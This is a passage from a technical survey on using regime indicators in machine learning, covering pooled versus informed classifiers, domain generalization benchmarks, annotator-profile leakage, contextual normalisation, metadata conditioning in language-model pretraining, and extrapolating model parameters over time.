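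They give an example with a single number, x, as the input. In regime 1, x lies between 0 and 2 and the answer is positive above 1. In regime 2, x lies between 4 and 6 and the answer is positive above 5. If regime 1 is more common, a pooled model limited to one threshold does best by setting it at 1, but then gets half of regime 2 wrong. An informed model of the same simple type moves its threshold with the regime and makes no mistakes. A more flexible pooled model also makes no mistakes, because the regime can be inferred from x. Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of gain disappears as the models become more expressive.

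They tested the prediction on PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories such as dog, guitar and house. The indicator was a short description of the style, such as "a pencil sketch". They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, leaving out each style in turn. They used existing image models to turn the pictures into features, and trained only a linear classifier on those features. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, first for the pooled classifier and then for the informed one.

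| Image model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.0 → 95.4 | 96.7 → 96.8 | 98.6 → 98.6 |
| DINOv2 | 87.6 → 89.0 | 93.8 → 94.1 | 96.1 → 96.3 |
| DINOv3 | 91.7 → 93.3 | 91.3 → 94.0 | 95.4 → 96.2 |

The large models gain less than the small ones in all three families, as the theory predicts. The medium DINOv3 model is an exception, and most of its gain comes from photographs, where accuracy rises from 79.6% to 90.8%.

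### Why pooled training is hard to beat

Researchers have developed many methods for domain generalization, the problem of performing well in regimes that were absent from the training data. Invariant risk minimization looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training regime. GroupDRO minimizes the error in the worst training regime, and CORAL makes feature statistics similar across regimes. On standard image benchmarks, well-tuned ordinary training on the pooled data from all training regimes often matches or beats these methods.

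An earlier version of Zhu and colleagues' paper, *Domain Generalization*, argues that researchers have mainly reported this result on datasets with covariate shift. A dog has the same label in a photograph and in a sketch, so one classifier can be right about both, and pooled training already aims for that classifier. The theory also explains why these methods do no better under posterior drift. They use regime labels in training but receive only x in deployment, and no function of x alone can have an average error below R_pool.

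Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, instead attribute the strength of pooled training to hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that influence both the inputs and the answer and whose distribution changes between regimes. Their main evidence comes from tables of data about people. For example, the relation between a household's attributes and whether it receives food stamps differs between US states because the eligibility rules differ. They cite Nastl and Hardt's study of 16 such datasets, in which models using every available variable did better in new regimes than models restricted to likely causes of the answer.

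A simulation by Reddy and colleagues shows how a hidden confounder can make a pooled model learn the wrong slope. Within each regime y rises with x, but the regimes with higher x have lower y overall, so a line fitted to all the data slopes down. Models trained with invariant risk minimization and GroupDRO had a similar error. When the researchers added summary statistics of x for each regime, such as its mean and quantiles, the model recovered the upward slope. Adding a variable related to the hidden confounder improved the predictions further, and adding the confounder itself gave the best results.

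The two explanations are compatible. On image benchmarks, the indicator adds little. In the tabular data, some of the ordinary inputs probably act as indicators, so a pooled model that uses all the inputs already has some information about the regime. A method that discards whatever varies between regimes would also discard this information.

### Two tests with posterior drift

Zhu and colleagues' other two experiments use data in which people give different answers to the same text. In one, the model predicts the star ratings of Amazon reviews. The regime is the reviewer, and the indicator is a sample of 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other people.

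The informed model predicted 73.4% of the ratings correctly, and the pooled model 72.2%. For the reviewer at the 10th percentile of accuracy, the informed model scored 56.4% and the pooled model 55.1%. The pooled model's average accuracy varied by about 1.1 points between training runs, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of a gain. But the informed version also had higher average accuracy in all four comparisons that used simpler classifiers on fixed text features, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. A reviewer's writing seems to reveal a little about how generously they rate.

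In the other experiment, the model predicts how positive or negative a particular annotator found a sentence, on a five-point scale. Four or five annotators labelled each sentence, and they often disagreed. Two rated a sentence about old people's appearance "very positive", two "somewhat positive" and one "very negative", so a pooled model could match at most two of the five. The regime is the annotator, and the indicator is a profile with twelve fields, including age, race, gender, education, income, politics and where the person grew up.

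With BERT, an early language model, pooled training reached 49.1%. Invariant risk minimization, GroupDRO and CORAL scored between 48.1% and 49.1%. D3G, which trains a separate output layer for each training regime and weights the layers using the indicator, reached 54.2%. Adding the profile to the input text gave 90.5%.

### Why the profiles helped so much

The sentiment test contains no new annotators. Zhu and colleagues trained on 59,235 labels from 1,481 people and tested on 1,419 labels from 878 people, for a total of 60,654 labels. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full dataset has exactly 60,654 labels from 1,481 annotators. So all 878 people in the test were also in the training set, which has about 40 labels per person on average. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), whose results Zhu and colleagues use for comparison,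 states that its training and test sets share the same annotators.

A model could therefore use the profile to identify the person. Orlikowski and colleagues found that four fields (age, gender, race and education) identify few people in this dataset. The most common combination covers 86 people, which is more than the number of people with a unique combination. Twelve fields separate people far better. Even if each of the other eight had only two equally common and independent values, about 70% of those 86 people would have a unique profile. Real fields are correlated, since people often live where they grew up, which lowers that share, but most also have more than two values, which raises it.

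Orlikowski and colleagues tested directly whether models use profiles in this way. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open-weights language model, on five datasets of subjective judgements, including this one. When the test annotators had also appeared in training, the four-field profile improved predictions, but an arbitrary ID number improved them much more, and adding the profile to the ID number gave almost no further improvement. The profile helped mainly with annotators whose combination of fields was unique. It gave no consistent improvement for annotators with common profiles and a negligible one for new annotators.

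Deng and colleagues found that giving a model information about annotators lowered its accuracy when the annotators were new. They gave BERT a learned vector for each annotator, another summarising that person's past labels, or both. On the sentiment data, using both raised accuracy from 47.1% to 64.6% for familiar annotators. For new annotators, the text-only model scored 43.9%, and the versions with annotator information scored between 37.0% and 40.8%. This is consistent with the ordering of the three error rates, which applies to the best possible classifiers. A trained model can learn a relation that does not hold for new people and do worse than a model trained without the indicator.

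Results from the simpler classifiers in Zhu and colleagues' appendix also suggest that models are recognizing individuals. A linear classifier can use the profile only to shift each label's score by a fixed amount, whatever the sentence. That is enough to capture a broad tendency, such as older people giving more positive labels, but profiles improved the linear classifiers by less than one percentage point (for example, from 45.9% to 46.4%). Profiles raised the accuracy of a small neural network using the same features from 55.1% to 78.5%. A neural network can learn how particular kinds of people respond to particular kinds of sentences, but it can also learn the habits of individuals.

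Recognition may not explain all of the gain. Deng and colleagues gave their models the annotator's identity directly, and their best result with any language model was 69.8%. Zhu and colleagues trained for ten passes through the data instead of three, with a learning rate five times as high, which may have helped their model memorise more about each person.

A score of 90.5% is also surprisingly high for this kind of task. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If the sentiment annotators changed their own labels that often, and at random, even a perfect model of each person could be right at most about 87% of the time. They may well have been more consistent than that, but they would have had to be very consistent for a model to score 90.5%.

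The test sentences are also few. They appear to come from *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, in which Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) took 169 sentences containing "old" from a community of older bloggers and made a second version of each by replacing "old" with "young". The quoted uncertainty of 0.2 points covers differences between training runs, and a different set of sentences could change the result by more.

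Demographic information can still help. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), adding demographics reduced the average error in predicting individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.79, whereas adding annotator IDs raised it to 0.92. Since explicit IDs didn't help, it is less likely that the improvement there came from recognizing individuals. Survey answers helped about as much as demographics, and using both reduced the error to 0.69. *Beyond Consensus* concludes that the effect of group identity depends on the task and doesn't uniformly predict how an individual will label. The 41-point gain is therefore a poor guide to whether profiles will help with new users. A better test would hold out all the data from some people, as the Amazon experiment did.

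### What the theorems assume

The error rates in the theorems are averages over a population of regimes, so they apply to a deployed system only if its new regimes come from the same population as those in training. For example, they no longer apply if an annotation company that recruited in the United States starts recruiting in India. Even when an informed model predicts better than a pooled one on average, it may predict worse for an annotator whose tastes differ from those of most people with the same profile.

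The theorems also assume that the classifier uses the true probabilities. A real model has to learn how the answers vary with the indicator, which requires many regimes as well as many examples. For instance, a model trained on a million labels from only three people can learn very little about the effect of age. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization* (2025) studies this requirement for a single predictor that must work in unseen regimes without adapting to them, and counts the regimes a learner needs separately from the examples.

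Some restriction on how regimes can differ is necessary too. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) finds that the usual statistical argument for extending results from observed regimes to new ones fails without one. One possible restriction is that the inputs for each answer follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in every regime. For linear classifiers, the number of training regimes needed then grows with the number of input dimensions and with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many regimes.

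The learned relation must also continue to hold. It would fail if people in their sixties judged sentences differently than people that age did when the training data were collected.

The guarantee doesn't cover indicator values that never occurred in training. Suppose that in the example with regimes A and B, the indicator one day reports a third value, C. In one possible world "yes" has a probability of 0.9 under C, and in another it has a probability of 0.2. The training data are identical in both worlds because they never include C, so any learning method must respond in the same way in both. If it answers "yes", it is wrong 10% of the time in the first world and 80% in the second. If it answers "no", the figures are 90% and 20%. Even a method that chooses at random can't keep its error below 50% in both worlds. The theorems remain true because C had a probability of zero in the population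 they average over, so errors under C don't affect the average.

In the PACS experiment, the informed models handled new indicator values. When sketches were the test set, the description "a pencil sketch" never appeared in training. But every test image had the same description, so in a linear classifier it could only shift each category's score by a fixed amount. The classifier still recognized dogs and guitars from the picture, and the right answers didn't depend on the style. Under posterior drift, the right answers change with the indicator, so predictions at a new indicator value require an assumption about how they change, for example that they change smoothly with age or follow a steady trend over time. Training data can test that assumption only within the range they cover.

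## Ways to build a model that changes with the indicator

Every method of using an indicator assumes something about how the right answers change with it. The simplest methods assume that the readings only shift and stretch as the indicator changes, so they correct the readings and leave the model unchanged. More flexible methods make the model's parameters depend on the indicator, which covers more kinds of change but usually requires data from more regimes.

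### Correcting the features

Contextual normalisation subtracts from each reading the value expected under the current conditions, then divides by the expected spread:

v = (x − μ(c)) / σ(c)

Here x is the reading, c is the indicator, μ(c) is the expected value and σ(c) is the typical variation around it. Suppose a healthy engine's exhaust averages 640°C at take-off on a 10°C day and 700°C on a 30°C day, with a typical variation of 10°C on both. A reading of 700°C becomes 0 on the hot day and +6 on the cold one. Turney and Halasz suggest colouring values above 5 or below −5 red on the technician's screen, so the technician would see a warning only on the cold day.

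Their conditions are five weather variables, including air temperature, pressure and humidity. For each type of acceleration, they set aside 16 runs of the healthy engine in varied weather. To correct a new recording, the program averages the two healthy runs in the most similar weather to get μ. It estimates the spread, σ, from the next six most similar runs. This tends to make σ too large, which they considered the safer error. An ordinary classifier then compares the corrected values with a library of known faults.

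Turney tested this with training and test recordings from different weather. A classifier that copies the diagnosis of the most similar past recording got 42% right on raw readings. Rescaling the readings by the average and spread of the healthy runs, ignoring the weather, raised accuracy to 46%. Taking the weather into account raised it to 57% or 53%, depending on how the program estimated the expected values. Most of the gain therefore came from the weather correction, not the healthy baseline.

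The full system was 64.0% accurate, against 32.2% for always answering "healthy". Turney and Halasz chose its settings by their scores on the same recordings, so its accuracy on new recordings would probably be a little lower. But many of the missed faults were so mild that technicians had reported no effect on the engine. Without the 38 mildest cases, accuracy was 74.0%.

Contextual normalisation corrects only for the way the conditions affect a healthy engine. If a leak raises the exhaust temperature by 40°C in cold weather and by 5°C in warm weather, the corrected readings will still differ between the two. The method also needs baseline runs that cover the conditions. On a day hotter than any in the baseline, the nearest-neighbour version subtracts roughly the exhaust temperature from the hottest runs, while a regression line continues upward. The line would be wrong for an engine whose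 computer holds the exhaust temperature constant on hot days.

Sometimes the indicator is only a name. In Turney's speech experiment, a program trained on eight speakers had to recognise vowels from seven others. A new speaker's identity can't be used to predict how that person's vowels sound, so Turney corrected each speaker's recordings using their average and spread. This requires no labels, but a real system would have to store some speech before it could correct any of it.

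### Adding the indicator to the input

The most direct alternative is to give the model the indicator as another input, so the engineer doesn't have to specify its effect. A flexible model can learn from training that the indicator reverses the meaning of a reading. Zhu and colleagues bounded the possible gain from this informed model.

An extra input is useful only if its values are meaningful in new regimes. Turney could use the speaker's sex as an input, because both sexes occurred in training, but not the speaker's identity. He also weighted each sound feature by how well it separated vowels relative to how much it varied within one vowel. Of the three techniques (normalisation, the extra input and weighting), two raised accuracy from 56% to 58% when used alone, and the other lowered it to 55%. Using all three together raised it to 66%. An indicator that seems useless with one method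 may therefore still help when methods are combined.

Because of this flexibility, the model may use the indicator to identify individuals instead of learning a general effect, as with the annotator profiles. The methods below restrict how the model can use the indicator, and they rely on this restriction when the indicator takes a new value.

### Weighting specialised predictors

D3G, which Yao, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations* (2023), assumes that regimes with similar descriptions have similar answers. It trains one network with a separate output layer, or head, for each training regime. For a new regime t it averages the heads' predictions:

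ŷ = Σ a(d,t) · f_d(x) / Σ a(d,t)

where f_d is the head for training regime d and a(d,t) is the similarity between the two regimes' descriptions. If one head gives a building a 90% chance of being residential and another gives it 30%, and the similarities are 0.8 and 0.2, the answer is 78%.

The similarities between regimes come partly from a fixed measure, such as geographical distance, and partly from a small network that learns from the regimes' descriptions which ones behave alike. Training also prepares the model for new regimes by having it predict each example using only the other regimes' heads, weighted by their similarity to the example's own regime.

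The learned similarities can correct a misleading description. Turkey is close to Syria and Saudi Arabia on the map, but its apartment buildings look more European in satellite images, and training weakened its links to both countries. But the learned similarities are unreliable on their own. On satellite images from 18 Asian countries, accuracy in the worst region was 26.9% with equal weights, 27.4% with map distances, 21.2% with only learned similarities, and 28.1% with map distances and learned similarities combined.

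Yao and colleagues gave the descriptions to all the rival methods as an extra input, so their results compare two ways of using the same indicator. On a larger set of satellite images, with changes in both region and time, D3G reached 39.5% in the worst region, compared with 37.6% for the best rival and 34.9% for ordinary pooled training with the extra input. On a test of how strongly molecules bind to proteins, D3G scored 78.7, equal weights 76.2 and ordinary training 74.1. Equal weights, which don't use similarity, therefore achieved nearly half of D3G's gain over ordinary training on this test.

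The extra input beat D3G by a wide margin in Zhu and colleagues' sentiment test, but the annotators in that test had also appeared in training. Yao and colleagues tested on regimes absent from training, so their comparison is better evidence of how the methods perform on new regimes.

Their theorem shows what the averaging costs. Up to constant factors, the error above that of the ideal predictor for the new regime is at most

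B + √( C / (n · N · Bʳ) )

Here B is how far from the new regime the method searches for similar ones, N is the number of training regimes, n is the number of examples in each, C is the complexity of the heads, and r is the number of values in a regime's description. Increasing B gives the method more regimes to average, but they are less similar to the new one. About N·Bʳ training regimes fall within that distance. With 1,000 training regimes and B at 0.1, that is about 100 regimes if the description is a single number, but only one if it has three. Adding detail to the description can therefore make the results worse unless the number of training regimes also grows.

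The method fails when nothing in training resembles the new regime. In a synthetic task with 15 regimes, D3G did well on most of the test regimes but not on those without close neighbours. A weighted average with positive weights also always falls within the range of the values it averages. If the right answer was 1, 2 and 3 in three successive years, no such average will give 4 in the fourth.

The related method *DA-MergeLoRA* (2026) trains a separate adapter, a small set of changes to a large image model's weights, for each known regime. A second network uses a batch of unlabelled images from the new regime, rather than a description of it, to determine how to merge the adapters. The method trains this network by repeatedly treating one known regime as if it were new.

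### Predicting a model's parameters

Averaging predictions requires a trained head for every known regime. Other methods use the description to predict part of the model itself. *Zero-Shot Domain Adaptation via Kernel Regression on the Grassmannian* (Yang and Hospedales, 2015) describes each regime by continuous numbers, such as a camera's angle and the time of day. It uses these numbers to predict a subspace for the new regime, made up of the few hundred directions, out of thousands, that capture most of the variation in its image features.

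The method predicts the new regime's subspace by searching for the one with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the known subspaces, giving more weight to regimes with similar descriptions. Simply averaging the known subspaces wouldn't work. For example, the arrows (1, 0) and (−1, 0) describe the same one-dimensional subspace, a line through the origin, but their average is (0, 0), which isn't a line. The set of all subspaces of a given size is called the Grassmannian, hence the term in the paper's title. Once the subspace is predicted, an existing alignment method uses it to match a labelled regime to the new one.

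Yang and Hospedales tested the method on nine versions of a set of office-product pictures, combining three levels of blur with three of darkness. Without any images from the middle version, the method raised average accuracy on it from 67.9% to 70.3%, compared with 72.9% for a classifier trained on that version. Accuracy improved on all nine versions when each was left out of training in turn. However, training still included every blur level and every darkness level, so only the combination was new. They acknowledge that the method is weak at extrapolation, which matters most for future dates, and that it assumes an accurate description.

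*AdaGraph* (Mancini, Rota Bulò and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea inside a deep network. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract an average from each internal value, divide by a spread, and apply a learned scale and offset. AdaGraph keeps separate averages, spreads, scales and offsets for each known regime and shares the rest of the network. For a new regime it takes a weighted average of these, and a known regime's weight falls quickly the more its description differs from the new one's. This is close to Turney's correction, but applied at many layers instead of only to the inputs. Only one of the known regimes needs labelled data.

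The AdaGraph paper tests its method on American high-school yearbook portraits, where the network had to classify the person's sex. Across decades, the predicted parameters raised accuracy from 82.3% to 87.0% before the network had seen any portraits from the target decade. Updating the parameters on the unlabelled portraits as they arrived raised accuracy to 88.6%. The same updates without AdaGraph's predicted starting point gave 86.2%, so the description still added 2.4 points after the new data had begun to arrive.

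The gain depends on how well the description captures the relevant differences. Across regions of the United States, predicting only the averages and spreads gave 91.6%, and predicting the scales and offsets as well gave 91.0%. Mancini and colleagues suspect that a region's position on the map misses cultural and historical differences. In a test on cars, using the year of manufacture and the camera's viewpoint as the description gave 60.1%, while inferring the regime from each picture gave 60.8%.

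Later systems predict more of the model from the indicator. *DCoPilot* (2026) uses a hypernetwork (a network that outputs the weights of another network) to produce a complete control policy for a data centre from its measured conditions and performance targets. This is gain scheduling with a learned function in place of the table, and it is equally vulnerable to wrong measurements.

*Proposal2Adapter* (2026) generates an adapter from a small set of unlabelled images instead of a description, without being given the regime's name. Using a sample avoids the problem of a wrong or badly encoded description, but the sample is available only once the new regime has begun. It also can't reveal posterior drift if the images look the same as before.

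### Language models trained with source addresses

Nearly every document used to train a language model has a web address that could serve as an indicator, but ordinary training discards it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's name before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. The model was trained to predict only the document's text. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. The ordinary model needed 50% more data to match it.

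Random codes in place of the site names also gave 56.7%, so the model didn't need to know what the names meant. It was enough to know which documents belonged together. Endings such as "org", which put millions of unrelated pages into one group, gave only 56.2%. (These are single training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence.)

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found that full web addresses reduced the amount of training data needed even more. After 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), their model matched one trained the ordinary way on 100 billion. The final gap in test scores was only 1.1 points, because scores rise slowly late in training. Labels for topic and format, with 576 possible combinations, didn't speed up training. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' schedule, possibly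 because they used different data and tests.

The two studies seem to disagree about topics, since Gao and colleagues found that short topics written by a language model worked almost as well as site names. The results may differ because one study's labels divide the documents more finely than the other's. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared coarse and fine versions of the same labels after 100 billion tokens of training.

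| Label before each document | Average score on nine tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, in tenths | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 |

Finer labels did better in both cases. Combining the address with the fine quality score sped up early training, but the advantage disappeared by the end.

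An indicator such as a coarse label can still steer a model even when it did nothing to speed up training. The model trained on coarse labels improved from 46.7% to 47.5% when the test questions came with a suitable topic and format. Similarly, Gao and colleagues' model answered 54.7% of a set of common-sense questions correctly with no web address in the prompt, 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with that of an anonymous message board.

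### When the indicator is missing in use

People seldom begin a question to a chatbot with a web address, so a model trained with site names also has to work without them. Gao and colleagues therefore ended training with a stretch of plain text. When they instead kept the site names throughout training and tested without them, the average score fell to 50.3%, more than five points below ordinary training.

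Artificial languages make the cause easier to study. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated strings of symbols from 32 grammars. Each grammar results from five choices, each between two sets of rules, and the metadata specifies some or all of these choices. Half of the training strings came with metadata. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a string, without metadata, and checked whether it completed the string grammatically. The table shows the percentage of grammatically correct strings by prompt length.

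| Choices revealed in training | 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| 1 | 80 | 82 | 88 | 86 |
| 3 | 7 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| 5 | 0 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

When prompts had only five symbols, the models trained with detailed metadata almost always failed. Simple classifiers trained on their internal activations could recover the grammar no better than chance at that length. With longer prompts these models caught up, and partial metadata gave a modest advantage.

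Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts. If x is the prompt, y the continuation and j the metadata, then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, j) · p(j | x)

where the sum runs over all possible values of j. The first factor is how to continue once the grammar is known, and the second is how to work out the grammar from the prompt. Metadata makes the first easier to learn but gives the model less reason to learn the second. Suppose that a short prompt makes grammar A 90% likely and grammar B 10%, and that they require different continuations. A model that can infer the grammar follows A and is right 90% of the time. A model that knows both grammars perfectly but can't tell which one applies is right half the time.

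Relying on an indicator that may be absent in deployment has a drawback, because the model can use the indicator instead of learning to make the inference itself. Omitting the metadata from half of the training strings wasn't enough to prevent this.

The failure on short prompts is clear, but one result fits the explanation for it poorly. At the fifth position in a string, the models' average error in predicting the next symbol was 0.8867 without metadata in training and 0.8866 with all of it. Models that had trouble inferring the grammar from a few symbols should have predicted the next one less well. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that better knowledge of each grammar makes up for worse inference on average, but it would be surprising for the two effects to cancel so exactly at every position they measured.

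Experiments on real text show a milder version. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's address-trained model beat the ordinary one by 1.1 points when each prompt contained five worked examples, but by only 0.2 with none. The address-trained model didn't collapse on the shorter prompts, perhaps because even one question in English reveals much about its subject. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) reports a related trade-off for a hypernetwork that builds a puzzle-solving model from worked examples. Adding a label for the puzzle type improved results on the 14 types in training but worsened them on unseen types.

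Putting the label after the document is a possible remedy, because the model must then predict the label from the text, an inference it can skip when the label comes first. In the *Beyond URLs* experiments, free-wording topics raised the average to 47.3% when placed at the end, as much as they did at the front, but addresses placed at the end hardly helped. Those tests used five worked examples per prompt, so they don't show whether putting labels at the end also protects performance on short prompts.

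### Choosing data from a written description

The best information about a new regime is often a sentence in a maintenance log or a patient's notes. *Language-Induced Priors for Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Zhou and Al Kontar, 2026) uses a language model to judge from such text which older datasets to learn from.

They repeatedly show the language model the description with a few of the older datasets and ask it to pick the most relevant one or none. They use multiple choice because language models are better at choosing than at stating probabilities. They use the answers to calculate a prior probability that each dataset is relevant. The method then alternates between two steps. It revises each probability according to how well the current model of the new regime explains that dataset, and it refits the model with the datasets weighted by the revised probabilities.

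The method revises the weight by Bayes' rule. If the prior probability is 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of relevance. If the dataset is 20 times as probable under a background model for irrelevant data as under the estimated model of the new regime, the odds become 1 to 5 and the weight drops to 0.17. The method discounts this evidence in the first rounds because its estimate of the new regime is still poor.

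Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated jet engines, using data from early in an engine's life to predict how its core speed would change. The description said that the aircraft flew in a desert and that dust had worn its compressor. During the first half of the engine's life, the predictions were better than those from a uniform prior. But the researchers had picked ten engines with fast-rising core speeds and written the description to hint at this, so the test shows that a correct hint helps.

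In a test with a simulated hopping robot, a wrong prior did better than a uniform one at first but later fell behind. The robot had to learn to move under the gravity of Venus, 8.87 m/s², with data from ten other gravities between 1 and 10. With 64 samples from the new environment, it scored 2,686 using a prior from Claude Opus 4.7 and 1,190 using a uniform prior. Gemini 3 Flash made reasoning errors and favoured a gravity of 7, and its prior gave a score of 1,702. By 512 samples, the score was 2,646 with the uniform prior and 1,767 with the wrong one, which took 1,024 samples to catch up. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the right value as data from the new regime accumulate, under any fixed prior that rules nothing in or out completely. This guarantee helps little early on, when the prior has the most influence.

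The method needs a description of only the new regime, whereas D3G and AdaGraph need one for every regime. But it also needs some data from the new regime, with labels if the task is prediction, so it can't be used before the first outcomes arrive. It also requires a model that assigns a probability to the data, a reasonable background model for irrelevant datasets, and at least one older dataset that resembles the new regime. If no older dataset does, the weights should all fall close to zero, and the model can learn only from the few samples from the new regime.

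## Time as the indicator

Time is the easiest indicator to read, because almost any system can read the date and the date is rarely missing or wrong. It is also one of the hardest to use. Outside air temperature returns to familiar values every year, but future dates are always outside the range of existing records, so using them always requires extrapolation.

Time is also only a stand-in for the things that change with it. Prices, fashions, laws and software each change for their own reasons, so a relation between the date and the right answer can hold for years and then end when one of those causes stops. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) gives a small example. It draws a time axis between texts of known dates, using their embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent texts. The axis puts texts from in-between dates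 in the right order, but extending it doesn't predict where earlier or later texts fall. The paper concludes that the axis reflects changes in subject matter, not time itself.

Predicting later text also seems to be harder than predicting earlier text. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tests language models on text from years other than the one they were trained on. The models do best on nearby years, and their errors grow faster for later years than for earlier ones. One likely reason is that the training text discusses events from earlier years but can't mention later ones.

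### Averaging past models or continuing their trend

Suppose a developer trains a model on each period's data and saves every version. The simplest plan for the next period is to keep using the latest version, whose parameters are θ_t. The alternatives fall into two families.

Averaging combines past versions, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Like D3G's weighted predictions, the result can't leave the range of the values that went into it. Extrapolation instead continues the latest change:

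θ̃ = θ_t + α · (θ_t − θ_{t−Δt}) / Δt

Here θ̃ is the forecast, Δt is the time between the two versions and α sets how far to move from the latest model. With versions one period apart, α = 1 repeats the last period's change and α = 0 keeps the latest model. A negative α moves back towards the older version, so α = −0.5 averages the two.

### A worked example with a turning point

Let the model have a single parameter whose best value over five periods is 0, 0.5, 0.87, 1.0 and 0.87. The table shows the error of three forecasts for each period from the third on, and the α that would have given the right answer. (The calculations use 0.866 in place of 0.87.)

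| Period | Best value | Keep the latest | Extrapolate, α = 1 | Average the last two | Exact α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.07 | −1.00 |

Extrapolation is clearly the most accurate method in period 3, but not in period 4, when the value rises more slowly. In period 5 it predicts 1.13, but the value falls back to 0.87, so its error is 0.27, compared with 0.13 for keeping the latest value. Averaging, until then the least accurate method, is now the most accurate.

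Tuning α on past data doesn't solve this. A developer who always uses the α that would have been right last time uses 0.73 in period 4 and gets an error of 0.13, no better than keeping the latest value. In period 5 the developer uses 0.37 and gets an error of 0.18, which is worse.

Someone who knew that the value follows a regular 12-period cycle around zero could get every forecast right. The next value in such a cycle is 1.73 times the latest value, minus the value before that, which gives 0.87 in period 5. But the first four values can't establish that there is a cycle, because they fit equally well with a value that rises to 1.0 and stays there.

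### A large test on real data

In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested both families on six tasks with real drift, without letting any method use future data. Two of the tasks were predicting news text and summarising news articles. For these they used language models with 70 million and 770 million parameters, updated them every month on articles from 2012 to 2016, and tested each version on the following 12 months.

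The other four tasks used yearly data and smaller networks. The networks had to predict a person's sex from an American yearbook portrait (the kind of data Mancini and colleagues used for AdaGraph), the topic of a news headline, the subject category of a scientific paper from its title, and land use from a satellite image. The tests extended between three and ten years ahead. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over those future years.

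| Method | Portraits | Headlines | Paper titles | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Average of past models | 87.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 28.6 |
| Extrapolation | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |
| Latest model, scaled down | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| One model trained on all past data | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |

No method consistently beat the latest model, and most did worse. The pooled model's lead on satellite images was about as large as the variation between training runs. Madaan and colleagues also tried invariant risk minimization, GroupDRO and CORAL, which did worse than the latest model on all four tasks.

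Scaling down was the one method that avoided harm. It multiplies every parameter of the latest model by the same number, such as 0.957 for the smaller news model. Parameters grow over successive rounds of training, and Madaan and colleagues think this makes the model overconfident on data unlike the latest batch. The benefit is small. In a yearly version of the summarising task, scaling down reduced the latest model's perplexity two years ahead from 7.66 to 7.59. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) On the four tasks in the table, it made practically no difference. The method also doesn't use the date, since it shrinks the parameters in the same way whatever direction they have been moving in.

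A badly chosen α wasn't the only reason extrapolation failed. For the summarising task, Madaan and colleagues also tuned α on future data, which their own rule didn't allow, to see what would have worked. The best value changed from month to month and was often below 1 or negative, much as in the example above.

Another reason is that different sets of parameters can make a neural network behave identically. Swapping two of its internal units changes the list of parameters but none of the outputs, so the difference between two versions may have little to do with any change in the data. Madaan and colleagues simulated a relation whose true coefficients followed a smooth curve. Extrapolation worked well there for the coefficients of a linear regression but not for the parameters of a small neural network. Starting each month's training from the previous month's model keeps neighbouring versions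 close together. This improved every method they compared, but not by enough to make extrapolation worthwhile.

There is at least one exception on real data. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) extrapolates from document-search models trained on collections from 2018, 2021 and 2022. With the extrapolation strength α set to 0.5, the extrapolated model beat the 2022 model on questions from December 2023. This is a single test, and nobody in 2022 could have known that 0.5 was the right strength.

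### Three methods that report success

Several more elaborate methods from 2025 and 2026 reportedly beat the latest model. Their tests mix real drift with artificial data that the researchers designed to change in a regular way.

Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, introduce LoTiC, which adds a small, time-dependent change to a large model's weights. The change at time t is B·F_t·A, where B and A stay fixed and only the small matrix F_t moves:

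F_t = exp(tW)

Each step multiplies F by the same matrix, exp(W), where W is learned, so the method assumes that the change from each period to the next follows one fixed rule.

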